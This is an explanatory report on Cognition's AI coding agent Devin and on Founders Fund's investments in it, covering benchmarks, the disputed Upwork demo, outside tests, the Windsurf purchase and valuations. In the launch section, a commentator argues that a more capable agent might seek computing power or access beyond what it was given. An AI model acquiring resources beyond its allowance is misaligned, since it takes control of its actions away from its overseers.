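# Founders Fund's investment in Cognition and its AI software engineer, Devin

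## The two investments of 2024 and the launch of Devin

Founders Fund is an American venture capital firm. It buys shares in young private companies, many of which never return the money, and counts on a few large successes to cover the losses. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the firm in 2005, and its best-known early investments include SpaceX, Palantir and Facebook. In early 2024 it led two funding rounds, weeks apart, in Cognition, a startup of about ten people that had built an AI agent for software work called Devin. A round can have several lead investors, who set the terms and usually put in the most money. Founders Fund was one of five in the round that Cognition (2026) announced on 3 December 2026, at a valuation of $78 billion.

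### The founders

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition and became its chief executive, chief technology officer and chief product officer, respectively. All three had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. Wu won three, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, and was chief technology officer of Lunchclub, a networking startup he co-founded, from 2017 to 2022. Slashdot's *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* excerpts Ashlee Vance's launch-day Bloomberg profile of the company, which describes the other two founders. Hao had been one of the top engineers at Scale AI, which helps other companies train AI systems. Yan had until recently been at Harvard, and asked Vance to leave his status there vague because he had not yet discussed it with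 his parents. The staff of ten split their time between Airbnbs in Silicon Valley and home offices in New York.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) counts ten IOI golds among the founding team. Its members had worked at companies including Google DeepMind, Waymo and the code-editor startup Cursor. This record was much of the evidence available to an early investor, and Vance described the backers as betting on the team as well as on Devin. The medals are good evidence of skill at short problems with exact specifications, but weaker evidence that the team can build a product that copes with large, old and badly documented code.

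Accounts of Cognition's founding date conflict. Some give August 2023. *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (Mollman, 2024) gives November 2023, and Turing Post traces that month to the founders' LinkedIn pages. Vance wrote on 12 March 2024 that the company had officially become a corporation only two months earlier, which points to January 2024. These accounts can all be true if the founders worked together for some months before they incorporated. Their first idea was a crypto company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* (2024), but they changed course as investors and engineers turned to AI.

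### How Devin works

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, uses tools such as a command line and a browser, and acts over many steps without a human directing each one. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the model repeatedly takes actions and receives feedback. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output, such as a list of files or an error message, goes back into the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and so on until it stops or runs out of time.

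Most programmers in early 2024 knew AI as code completion. GitHub Copilot, the leading product, suggested the next lines as a programmer typed, but the programmer still decided what to build, ran the code and found the errors. Cognition gave Devin the tools to do those things too: a shell (the command line), a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the user's machine. The user describes a job in plain language. Devin makes a plan, works through it while showing its progress, and takes corrections along the way. In Vance's example, a user asks for a website that maps all the Italian restaurants in Sydney, and Devin searches for the restaurants, collects their addresses, writes the site and publishes it.

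The loop's benefit is easiest to see in one of the bug fixes that Cognition published. The bug report, from the Python library scikit-learn, included a suggested line of code. Devin inserted the line unchanged, but it used a variable that did not exist yet. A completion tool would have stopped there and left the programmer with the broken line. Devin added the test from the bug report, ran it, got errors, corrected the line and ran the test again, this time successfully.

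Cognition did not explain how it had built Devin. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had trained it using models from OpenAI, in which Founders Fund also held shares.

### The launch of 12 March 2024

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) claimed that Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", recall the relevant context at every step, learn over time and fix its own mistakes. Wu presented seven demonstrations. In one, Devin read a blog post and then ran an image model it had not used before. In another, it built a website for the Game of Life, a simple simulation, and put it online. In others, it fine-tuned a language model given only a link to a research repository, and fixed a logarithm bug in the algebra library sympy. The last demonstration was a paid job from Upwork, a website where clients post freelance work,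 but the video turned out to misrepresent what Devin had done. Readers could not try Devin for themselves because it was in early access, with a waiting list.

Reactions split roughly between people who took the videos at face value and people who wanted to use the product first. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it the first demo of any agent that seemed to reach human level and work reliably. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* was much less enthusiastic, noting that outsiders had only videos and the accounts of people with access, and that Devin looked like a prototype with a lot of work still to do. The investor David Sacks, quoted by Mollman, made probably the most useful comment. He liked the approach for new projects but expected far more trouble in existing code bases, and added that Devin was "gonna demo really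 well". New projects are easier and make better demos, but most paid software work happens in existing code.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was both impressed and alarmed in *On Devin*. He assumed that Cognition had picked its best demos, but still judged Devin a clear advance at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. An agent with a command line can run anything it downloads from the internet, so he would not let one near a computer that held his passwords or files. Cognition's sandbox partly addresses this by keeping the agent off the user's own machine, but it doesn't protect accounts the user lets the agent log in to. He also expected agents to pile up code that nobody could maintain. An agent will probably go ahead with a bad project that a senior engineer might have advised a manager against.

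Mowshowitz was more concerned about Devin's successors. Cognition had designed Devin to find ways around obstacles. He argued that a much more capable agent, given a goal that required more computing power or access than it had, would at some point try to get more. Agents that write software well could also help to build better agents, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He said he was not worried about any of this "for Devin as it exists right now", but he was troubled by the direction of development and by how few precautions anyone seemed likely to take.

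Mowshowitz also confused two of the launch claims when he took 13.8% to be the share of Upwork jobs that Devin could do. The figure came from a benchmark unrelated to Upwork, and it was the only claim in the launch post that outsiders could examine properly.

### The SWE-bench result

SWE-bench tests AI systems on 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the system receives the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve it. The system does not have access to the unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as intended) that accompanied the real fix, and it scores only if its changed code passes all of them.

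Cognition published its method three days after the launch. To save time, its staff tested Devin on a random sample of 570 of the 2,294 issues, about a quarter. For each one, they copied the project into Devin's environment and deleted the later history and the link to GitHub so that Devin could not fetch the real fix. They also set up the Python environment in advance. Devin then had up to 45 minutes to work from a standard prompt containing the text of the issue, with no further help. When it finished, the staff restored the original test files in case Devin had altered them, kept its other changes, and added and ran the real tests.

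Devin solved 79 of the 570, or 13.86%. The standard error for a sample of that size is √(0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570), or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3 points either way. Its score on the full set would probably have been between 11% and 17%.

Cognition scored Devin's results itself, but it was fairly open about the process. It released the scoring code and all of Devin's edits so that anyone could rerun the tests. Because Devin had internet access, staff read through the successful runs to check that it had not looked up the answers. They also acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had probably been trained on these popular projects, a problem shared by the models in the comparison. They described failures too. In one, Devin edited the wrong class in sympy and changed one comparison operator when four needed changing. Another attempt failed because Devin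 added an option to several of scikit-learn's datasets but missed two.

The comparison with earlier systems is more questionable than the score itself. Wu compared Devin's 13.86% with a previous best of 1.96%, or 4.80% for a model told exactly which files to edit, and noted that Devin had no such help. One enthusiast quoted by Mowshowitz thought this made the result even more impressive. But the earlier models had a far bigger handicap. They read the issue and some files, then wrote a single answer without testing it, whereas Devin could search the whole project, run its code, read the errors and try again for 45 minutes. In its technical report, Cognition was more careful on this point than in the launch post and acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable.

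| System | What it received | Could run code and retry | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 with a search program | The issue, plus files the program picked | No | 1.96% |
| Claude 2, "assisted" | The issue, plus the exact files to edit | No | 4.80% |
| Devin | The issue and the whole project | Yes | 13.86% (79 of 570) |
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | The issue and the whole project | Yes | 12.47% (286 of 2,294) |

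Yang and colleagues at Princeton ran an experiment that suggests how much the handicap mattered. They used SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler issues. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of them when it had to answer in one go from files that a search program had picked. With only an ordinary Linux shell and a worked example in its prompt, the same model solved 11%. Being able to act and retry therefore raised the success rate roughly fourfold, and this probably explains a good part of Devin's lead over the old baselines.

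Cognition's own data also support this. Of the runs that passed, 72% took more than ten minutes, which suggests but does not prove that Devin's success depended heavily on repeated attempts. In a further experiment, the company gave Devin the final tests along with the issue, and the success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Cognition acknowledged that this result should be treated separately because Devin could see the tests it had to pass. The experiment also revealed a flaw in the benchmark. One hidden test required an error message whose exact wording could not be guessed from the issue, so no system could achieve a perfect score without seeing the tests.

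The last row of the table is awkward for Cognition because it shows a university group nearly matching Devin's score. The Princeton group released SWE-agent, a free and open-source agent, on 2 April 2024, according to noze's *SWE-agent*, three weeks after Devin's launch. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition* reported an initial score of 12.29% at the time, and the paper in May reported 12.47% on the full set. That was about 1.4 points below Devin's score, well within Devin's margin of error. SWE-agent used a model that any developer could rent and cost an average of $1.59 per solved issue, so if Cognition had an advantage that was hard to copy, SWE-bench did not measure it.

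Scores have since risen far above all these figures. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human engineers had checked. The original set, used to test Devin in 2024, had more flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of its tests rejected correct fixes and some issue descriptions were too vague. The early scores, including Devin's, may therefore be somewhat too low. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, after finding that leading models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the two Anthropic models solved about 80%.

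### The money

Founders Fund first invested in Cognition before the public had heard of Devin. Wu's launch post mentioned a $21 million Series A, a startup's first large funding round, led by Founders Fund. Smaller backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Elad Gil and Sarah Guo. The Wall Street Journal reported that the round valued Cognition at $350 million and that Thiel himself had helped lead the investment.

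After the launch, Cognition turned down offers at valuations closer to $1 billion. On 30 March, The Wall Street Journal reported that Cognition was in talks with investors, including Founders Fund, at a valuation of up to $2 billion, nearly six times the figure a few weeks earlier. The company had no meaningful revenue. Writing the next day, Mollman quoted Albert Edwards, a strategist at the bank Société Générale and a long-standing sceptic, as saying that "every bubble has a compelling narrative", and compared the talks with other steep rises in valuation that season, such as Perplexity's jump from $520 million to $1 billion within a few months.

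On 24 April The Information reported that Founders Fund had led a $175 million investment in Cognition at a valuation of $2 billion, including the new money. It cited an investor who had reviewed the terms. Critics had by then criticized the Upwork video in detail, and The Information wrote that the money came even after Cognition "appeared to flub its product launch". It is unclear whether Founders Fund knew of the criticism before the two sides settled the terms, because talks had begun in March and the settlement date is not known.

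These figures set an upper limit on the share of Cognition that the investors can have bought. If the $350 million valuation included the new cash, $21 million bought 6% of the company (21/350). If it didn't, the share was about 5.7% (21/371). The Information specified that the $2 billion valuation in the second round included the new money, so $175 million bought 8.75% (175/2,000). New shares dilute the old ones, so the first 6% would have shrunk to about 5.5%, and all the investors in the two rounds together would have ended up with roughly 14% of Cognition for $196 million.

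Nearly nine tenths of that money was invested at the higher price. The new valuation, which Founders Fund had helped set as lead investor, also raised the paper value of the shares from the first round about fivefold, from $21 million to some $110 million. The amount Founders Fund itself invested in either round is not public.

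## The Upwork video and outside tests of Devin, 2024 to 2026

The Upwork video was the boldest part of the launch because it suggested that clients were already paying for Devin's work. Wu wrote that Cognition had given Devin real jobs on the site "and it could do those too!" In its announcement, which The Pragmatic Engineer quoted, the company claimed that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork". The video's description promised that viewers would watch Devin get paid for work. The Information reported that people on X and Reddit declared software engineering dead as a career.

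### What Devin did for the client

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer with 35 years' experience, critiqued the Upwork video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. Brown uses AI coding tools himself and objected mostly to Cognition's claims.

The client had found a public repository of models that detect road damage. 80 Level's *“First AI Software Engineer” Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the job post. In the post's first sentence, the client wanted to "make inferences" with the models, which means running them on new data. In the second, the client asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a server rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence and told it to figure out the rest. Devin therefore wrote and ran code and compiled a report on the results, but didn't write the instructions the client had asked for.

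*Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024), a summary by the developer-hiring company Gun.io of Brown's video, lists what the instructions should have covered. The client needed to know which type of server and operating system to rent, how to install a four-year-old model on the server, and how to move data on and off. Brown argued that settling such questions with a customer is the hardest and slowest part of a software engineer's job, and that AI was bad at it. Cognition's prompt left that part out, so the Upwork video can't show whether Devin would have written good instructions.

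Brown also pointed out that the errors Devin finds and fixes in the video were its own. A viewer would naturally assume that they were in the client's repository, but Brown looked for the files there and could not find them, because Devin had created them itself. Fixing its own mistakes is useful, but much less impressive than finding errors in someone else's code.

Most of this code was also unnecessary. Brown found that the repository's own instructions still worked after a small change. Once he set up a suitable server, he only had to run "literally two commands with the right paths". Devin's long checklist of completed steps made the job look far more complicated than it was.

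Devin was also slow. prog.world's *Devin AI* reports that the first message visible in the video was sent at 15:24 and the last at 21:41, a little over six hours later. Brown did the job in about 30 minutes, though Devin may have spent some of the six hours waiting for a person to reply. The edited video did not make the delay apparent.

A second YouTube critic, Felipe of the channel Computer Vision Engineer, went through Devin's mistakes. 80 Level calls him the creator of the task, which would make him the client and the person best placed to say whether Cognition delivered anything. Other accounts describe him only as another critic, and there is no known first-hand confirmation that he posted the job. Even without his account, the wording of the post is enough to show that Devin did a different job.

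### The replies to Brown

The false claim was in the video's description, and Wu's launch post and the company's announcement both included a version of it. The sentence about Upwork was still in Wu's post in June 2026. Some people defended Cognition by saying that the claim was in the description and not in the footage. Somebody in marketing might have written the description without asking the engineers, and this would be a fair defence if the claim had appeared only there. Brown was harshest about the promise of payment. Tangermann quotes him calling it "just a lie" in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*. The footage shows no client accepting or paying for the work.

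Another reply was that companies always select their demonstrations. Cognition clearly did, since the words "road damage" are visible in the Upwork search box. This is normal practice, as 80 Level and prog.world both accepted, but it makes the result look worse, because Cognition could have picked almost any job on the site and it published one in which Devin had not produced what the client wanted.

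The point about speed is easier to answer, because an agent that works unattended for six hours may still cost less than half an hour of an engineer's time. This is true only if the result is usable and quick to check, since an engineer can easily lose more time reading bad code than the agent saved. The video did not show whether Devin's work met these conditions.

Others thought it unfair to judge Devin by one video when early users were praising it on social media. Those users had access that Brown did not, but few published enough detail for others to check their claims. Brown himself called what Devin had done "kind of impressive" and wished the company "had been truthful and took the win".

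Cognition does not seem to have answered him on its blog. It listed nine posts there between March and December 2024, and none of their titles or summaries mentions the Upwork dispute. The company may have replied on social media or in interviews.

### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Cognition released Devin generally on 10 December 2024, which gave outsiders a proper chance to test it. The price started at $500 a month for a team of any size, according to VentureBeat's *Devin 1.2*. A month later, three members of the AI research lab Answer.AI published the most detailed early test. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described 20 tasks from their own work and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results.

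Devin did well on the first task Husain and colleagues gave it, which was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking and database service, into Google Sheets. It read the documentation for both services, wrote a script and guided the user through Google's cloud console to set up the necessary permissions. The task took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's time, so the argument for slow, cheap work holds in cases like this.

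One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a feature that compared a user's input with values in a database, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. The team also asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin kept trying for more than a day and invented features that Railway did not have. Husain and colleagues classed the result as inconclusive because no agent could have done the job, though a good engineer would probably have found the problem quickly and reported it.

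The published list of tasks allows a breakdown by type of work:

| Type of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code. This fits David Sacks's prediction at the launch, but the sample is too small to confirm the prediction. If the three successes had been distributed at random among the 20 tasks, there would have been about a one-in-seven chance that none involved existing code. Husain and colleagues saw no pattern that would have predicted which tasks would work, and this worried them more than the failures did.

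The overall success rate is just as uncertain. Three successes in 20 is 15%, but with so few tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5% to 36%. That interval is also valid only if the tasks were a random sample of software work, which they were not. At least three of the failures involved nbdev, a tool for writing Python software in notebooks. Few companies use nbdev, so a team with more common tools might have had better results. But Husain had not found nbdev and the lab's other tools to be a problem with Cursor, an AI code editor in which a programmer can correct the model after each small step.

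Whitaker's objection would apply even if Devin succeeded more often. The tasks it could do were so small and well defined that he might as well do them himself, and he expected it to fail on the larger ones, where it could have saved him time. This was a poor bargain at $500 a month. Cognition cut the entry price to $20 a month with Devin 2.0. SiliconANGLE (2025), which reported the cut on 3 April, said that adoption had stalled as cheaper rivals appeared.

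### Public pull requests

Larger samples come from GitHub, where agents leave a visible record. Devin can submit a finished change as a pull request, which the code base's maintainers then merge or reject. For *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by 22 June 2025. Devin opened 24,893 of them, in 3,857 repositories. In popular projects, maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests less often than human developers', and the agents' changes tended to be structurally simpler.

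*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a later version of the same data to compare the agents with one another. It included only closed pull requests that somebody other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, from repositories with a permissive licence and at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). This left 7,156 pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests | Accepted, all weeks | Accepted, 19 May to 30 July 2025 |
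|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 68.0% |

Devin ranks last over the whole period, but the comparison is unfair because its record starts in December 2024, two months before any other agent's and about five months before most of them. In the 11 weeks when all five agents were active, Devin was level with Copilot and about 12 points behind Codex. Claude Code's figures are much less certain than the rest because they come from so few pull requests.

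Even 61.6% is far above Answer.AI's 15% or Devin's SWE-bench score, but these rates measure different things. Users choose which jobs to give an agent, can drop a bad attempt before it becomes a pull request, and can ask for corrections before the merge.

The gap was widest for bug fixes, which Cognition had used to advertise Devin at the launch. Maintainers accepted 45.6% of Devin's, compared with 83.0% of Codex's and 80.4% of Cursor's. Some of the gap may come from differences between the projects rather than the agents. In the popular repositories that Li and colleagues studied, Devin opened 2,729 pull requests in only 130 projects, about 21 in each, while Codex opened a similar number across 467. A few strict maintainers could therefore lower Devin's average considerably. Pinna and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not correct for this kind of clustering.

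They also found that Devin was the only agent whose acceptance rate rose consistently. It gained 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, going from about 60% to about 80% on a smoothed curve. The weekly figures varied widely, and a straight line explains only about a third of their variation (R² = 0.34). The 80% is also well above the 68.0% in the table, even though the table covers roughly the last third of the period. This is probably because some of the best weeks had few pull requests, and the weekly trend counts every week equally.

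New features' share of Devin's pull requests was 9.8 percentage points higher later in the period, and maintainers accept features less often than documentation (66.1% against 82.1% across all the agents), so easier work does not explain the rise. Better models may well have helped, but users also learn which jobs to delegate, and the April 2025 price cut, in the middle of the period, probably changed who was using Devin. Pinna and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

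The newest outside figures come from Amplifying's *Devin*, a page on a site that tracks coding agents on public GitHub. Users merged 70.4% of the 83,590 pull requests that Devin opened between 24 August and 18 October 2026. An earlier snapshot, covering 22 June to 16 August, showed 60.3% of 63,599. The samples are too large for chance to explain the rise, but a change in users could. The most recent pull requests in each snapshot, about 12,600, came from 1,756 people in the earlier one and 1,220 in the later one, so heavy users had more influence on the later figure.

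A merge can also be weak evidence of quality. In Amplifying's data, 86.9% of the merged pull requests from the later period had no review on record, and the median time from opening to merging was 23 minutes in a sample of 120 from August. Many of these merges were probably users accepting work they had requested themselves. Review was more common in repositories that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars, where a human had reviewed about half of the merged changes. Pinna and colleagues excluded pull requests on which nobody but the creator had commented, so their rates cannot be combined with Amplifying's to show a trend.

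None of these studies covers private company code, where most paid software work takes place. Acceptance is also a weak measure of quality, because a merged change can contain bugs that nobody notices for months, and a maintainer can reject a good change for reasons unrelated to the code.

The tests of 2024 and early 2025 also no longer reflect what Devin can do. In September 2026, the Cognition engineer Eric Lu used Devin to develop and run software that factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. It was the largest number in the challenge that anyone had publicly factored. An expert chose the problem and directed the work, so the result is evidence of what Devin can do under expert direction, not of how it handles an ordinary client's request.

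### Cognition's own review

*Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which Cognition wrote for potential customers about eighteen months after the launch, reports that users merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. These figures include private code, but Cognition gave no sample size and did not explain how it had counted. The 67% is fairly believable because it is close to the 68.0% that Pinna and colleagues found in public projects in mid-2025. The 34% is harder to check because the public record begins only in late December 2024, when Devin's merge rate in popular projects was already around 60%.

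According to Cognition, Devin does best on tasks with clear requirements and verifiable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Cognition's examples are mostly repetitive work in bulk. At one large bank, Devin converted each file of an old data-processing system in three to four hours, compared with 30 to 40 for a human engineer. At another organisation, it fixed security flaws in a minute and a half each, compared with half an hour for a developer. Cognition named neither customer and presumably chose its best cases. But it is plausible that Devin does well at such jobs, because a company with thousands of similar files can write the instructions once and check the results the same way each time.

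The list of weaknesses is more informative, since Cognition had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. Devin usually did worse when users added requirements after it had started, which fits Flath's experience at Answer.AI, where he kept making changes until he would have been better off starting again. Cognition also conceded that Devin could not handle an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement, as a senior engineer could, and that engineers had to define the work carefully beforehand. On Upwork, defining the work would have meant finding out what the client wanted, the part of the job that Brown had accused the company of leaving out.

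## The purchase of Windsurf and Cognition's growth, 2025 to December 2026

In July 2025 Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf, a startup that made a code editor with built-in AI. The purchase more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue and gave it a product for the work that engineers could not hand over to Devin. By December 2026 investors had raised Cognition's valuation from $4 billion to $78 billion.

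### The Windsurf deal

Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen founded Windsurf in 2021 as Codeium and renamed it in April 2025. In early May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Mohan posted "Big announcement tomorrow!" the same day, but according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, no news followed. One obstacle was Microsoft, whose relationship with OpenAI would have given it access to Windsurf's technology. The delay also hurt Windsurf's product. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) reports that when a sale to OpenAI looked likely, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models, which then led in coding.

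OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate had run out by Friday 11 July, according to *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025). That day Google announced that it had hired Mohan, Chen and some of their researchers. It paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and took no stake in the company, according to *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (Cai, Hu and Lamba). The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 40 people left, and that half the money went to their pay packages and half to Windsurf's investors.

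Founders Fund was one of those investors and presumably received part of Google's money. The investors also kept their shares in Windsurf, so Founders Fund probably owned part of both companies when Cognition made its offer. The size of its Windsurf stake is not public.

Most of Windsurf's 250 or so employees stayed behind. Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years and get none if they leave in the first year. On Sunday 13 July, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* (Walker, 2025) reported that staff would be paid for shares they had already earned. The prospects for everyone else, including the many who had been there less than a year, were still unclear.

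Cognition first called Windsurf after five o'clock on Friday 11 July, and the two companies signed an agreement on the morning of Monday 14 July. According to *Cognition AI to Acquire Windsurf After Google Licensing Deal*, Cognition bought Windsurf's intellectual property, product, brand and business. Windsurf had $82 million in annual recurring revenue, at least 350 business customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users. Its recurring revenue was slightly higher than Cognition's, which had been $73 million in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026).

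The companies did not disclose the price. Everything-PR, a public relations site and not a strong source, reports about $250 million. If that is right, Cognition paid about three times Windsurf's recurring revenue. Cognition's own latest valuation at the time was about 55 times its recurring revenue. Windsurf was cheap because it had just lost its founders and much of its research team.

The employees did better than Walker had feared. Cognition gave all of them a financial share in the deal, waived the one-year minimum and let them earn their shares faster, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. Anthropic also restored access to Claude. But about three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of the Windsurf staff and offered nine months' salary to any of the remaining 200 or so who chose to leave, according to The Information's *Cognition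 Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. Those who stayed could expect six-day, 80-hour weeks. Jeff Wang, the former head of business who had taken over from Mohan, defended the offer to Axios as a way to ensure people knew what they were signing up for. He expected the vast majority to stay.

### Why Cognition wanted an editor

Devin works unattended, whereas an editor such as Windsurf lets a programmer correct the AI as it works, which Husain at Answer.AI had preferred. In a note to staff, published as *The Next Chapter*, Wang said an engineer would plan a task in Windsurf with the help of Devin's knowledge of the code, delegate parts of it to "a team of Devins" and tackle the hardest parts in the editor. This is a sensible way to handle Devin's trouble with vague or changing requirements, because an engineer who has planned the work can give Devin the clear parts and keep the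 rest.

Windsurf had lost much of its engineering talent but kept a strong sales and marketing organisation, and Wang told Axios that Cognition wanted to fill a gap in those areas. Windsurf's 350 business customers were also obvious potential customers for Devin. Cognition later reported that business usage had grown more than tenfold in the first five months of 2026, but the sales team's contribution cannot be separated from that of better models.

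On 2 June 2026 Cognition renamed the Windsurf editor Devin Desktop. Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ* said it was the same editor with the same features, but with a screen for managing several agents at once now "front and center". In *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, Cognition described the product as a full editor with an agent manager built in, "not the other way around", presumably to reassure programmers who still liked to edit code themselves.

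Few engineers at Cognition seem to write code by hand. Devin's share of the company's code rose from 13% in December 2025 to 89% in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) attributes the remaining 11% to agents in Windsurf, which leaves no code written by hand. These are Cognition's own figures, and they measure who committed the code, not how much time engineers spent on planning, instructions and review.

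### Funding and revenue

Cognition raised money five times between March 2025 and December 2026:

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investors | Founders Fund's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Probably $100 million or more | $4 billion | 8VC, reportedly | Not known |
| September 2025 | About $400 million | $10.2 billion | Founders Fund | Led |
| May 2026 | Over $1 billion | $26 billion | Lux Capital, General Catalyst, 8VC | Took part |
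| September 2026 | Over $2 billion | $48 billion | Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, perhaps with others | Led or took part |
| December 2026 | Over $3 billion | $78 billion | Avenir, Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Khosla Ventures, Lightspeed | Co-led |

The March 2025 amount is an estimate. Wang wrote in July 2025 that Cognition had raised over $300 million in total, of which the two 2024 rounds account for $196 million. Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025) confirms the $4 billion valuation and that Founders Fund led the September round.

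It is unclear whether Founders Fund helped lead Cognition's September 2026 funding round. In *Do it all with Devin* (2026), Cognition wrote that Andreessen Horowitz and Accel had led the round "alongside existing investors Founders Fund, General Catalyst, and Avenir". Its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), used the same words. This could mean that all five firms led the round, or that the last three only invested in it. The summary attached to Cognition's page names only Andreessen Horowitz and Accel as leads. But the announcement lists more than 30 "other investors" separately, so Founders Fund probably had a larger role than an ordinary backer.

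Cognition's valuation tripled between May and December 2026. Over the same period its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew almost as fast:

| Round | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | Almost $900 million | 53 |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | Over $1.4 billion | 56 |

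If investors had still been paying 53 times revenue in December, revenue of $1.4 billion would have given Cognition a valuation of about $74 billion. Revenue growth therefore accounts for about $48 billion of the $52 billion increase in valuation, and a higher price per dollar of revenue for only about $4 billion.

This makes the reliability of the revenue figure very important, but Cognition has not published how it calculates the figure. A company can reach a run-rate of $1.4 billion by multiplying one month's sales of $117 million by 12, so an unusually good month can inflate the result. Profit also can't be calculated from revenue alone, and Cognition has not published its costs, which include paying other companies for many of the models that Devin uses.

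A good part of Cognition's revenue growth in the year before May 2026 came from buying Windsurf. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* reported a rise from $37 million to $492 million in 12 months, or about thirteenfold. The starting figure cannot include Windsurf, which had $82 million on its own. Adding that to Cognition's $73 million in June 2025 gives a combined $155 million. Revenue still grew fast from there, by a little over threefold in 11 months.

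Growth in 2026 did not depend on a purchase of that size. Run-rate revenue rose by about 19% a month between the May and September announcements and about 17% a month from then until December. Cognition rounded the figures, so the difference is too small to count as a slowdown. Cognition reported that Devin's merged pull requests per day had risen 95% since September. Run-rate revenue rose only about 56% over the same period, so the company earned roughly a fifth less per merged pull request. It had meanwhile made Devin's sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient, and may have passed some of the saving on to customers.

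When Bloomberg reported in November that Cognition was in funding talks at a $75 billion valuation, Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked, "Why does this company need $5bn" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*). Cognition eventually announced a little over $3 billion in new funding, which brought its total for 2026 to more than $6 billion. It said it would spend the new money on agents that work as a team and on software security, but gave no budget for either.

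### What early investors gained

Between Founders Fund's first investment and December 2026, Cognition's valuation rose about 223-fold, from $350 million to $78 billion. An early investment gained less than that because every later round diluted it. If a company raises an amount m at a valuation V that includes the new money, the existing owners' share is multiplied by 1 − m/V. In December 2026, for example, m was about $3 billion and V was $78 billion, so the owners kept about 96% of their previous share.

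The effect compounds over several rounds. The investors in the first round of 2024 would have held about 6% of Cognition. The factors for the six later rounds multiply to 0.76, so their share would have fallen to about 4.5%, worth $3.5 billion at the latest valuation. The table shows the same calculation for the three rounds that Founders Fund led before December 2026.

| Round | Money raised | Rise in Cognition's valuation since | Rise in value of the investment, at most |
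|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | $21 million | 223-fold | About 169-fold |
| April 2024 | $175 million | 39-fold | About 32-fold |
| September 2025 | $400 million | 7.6-fold | About 6.8-fold |

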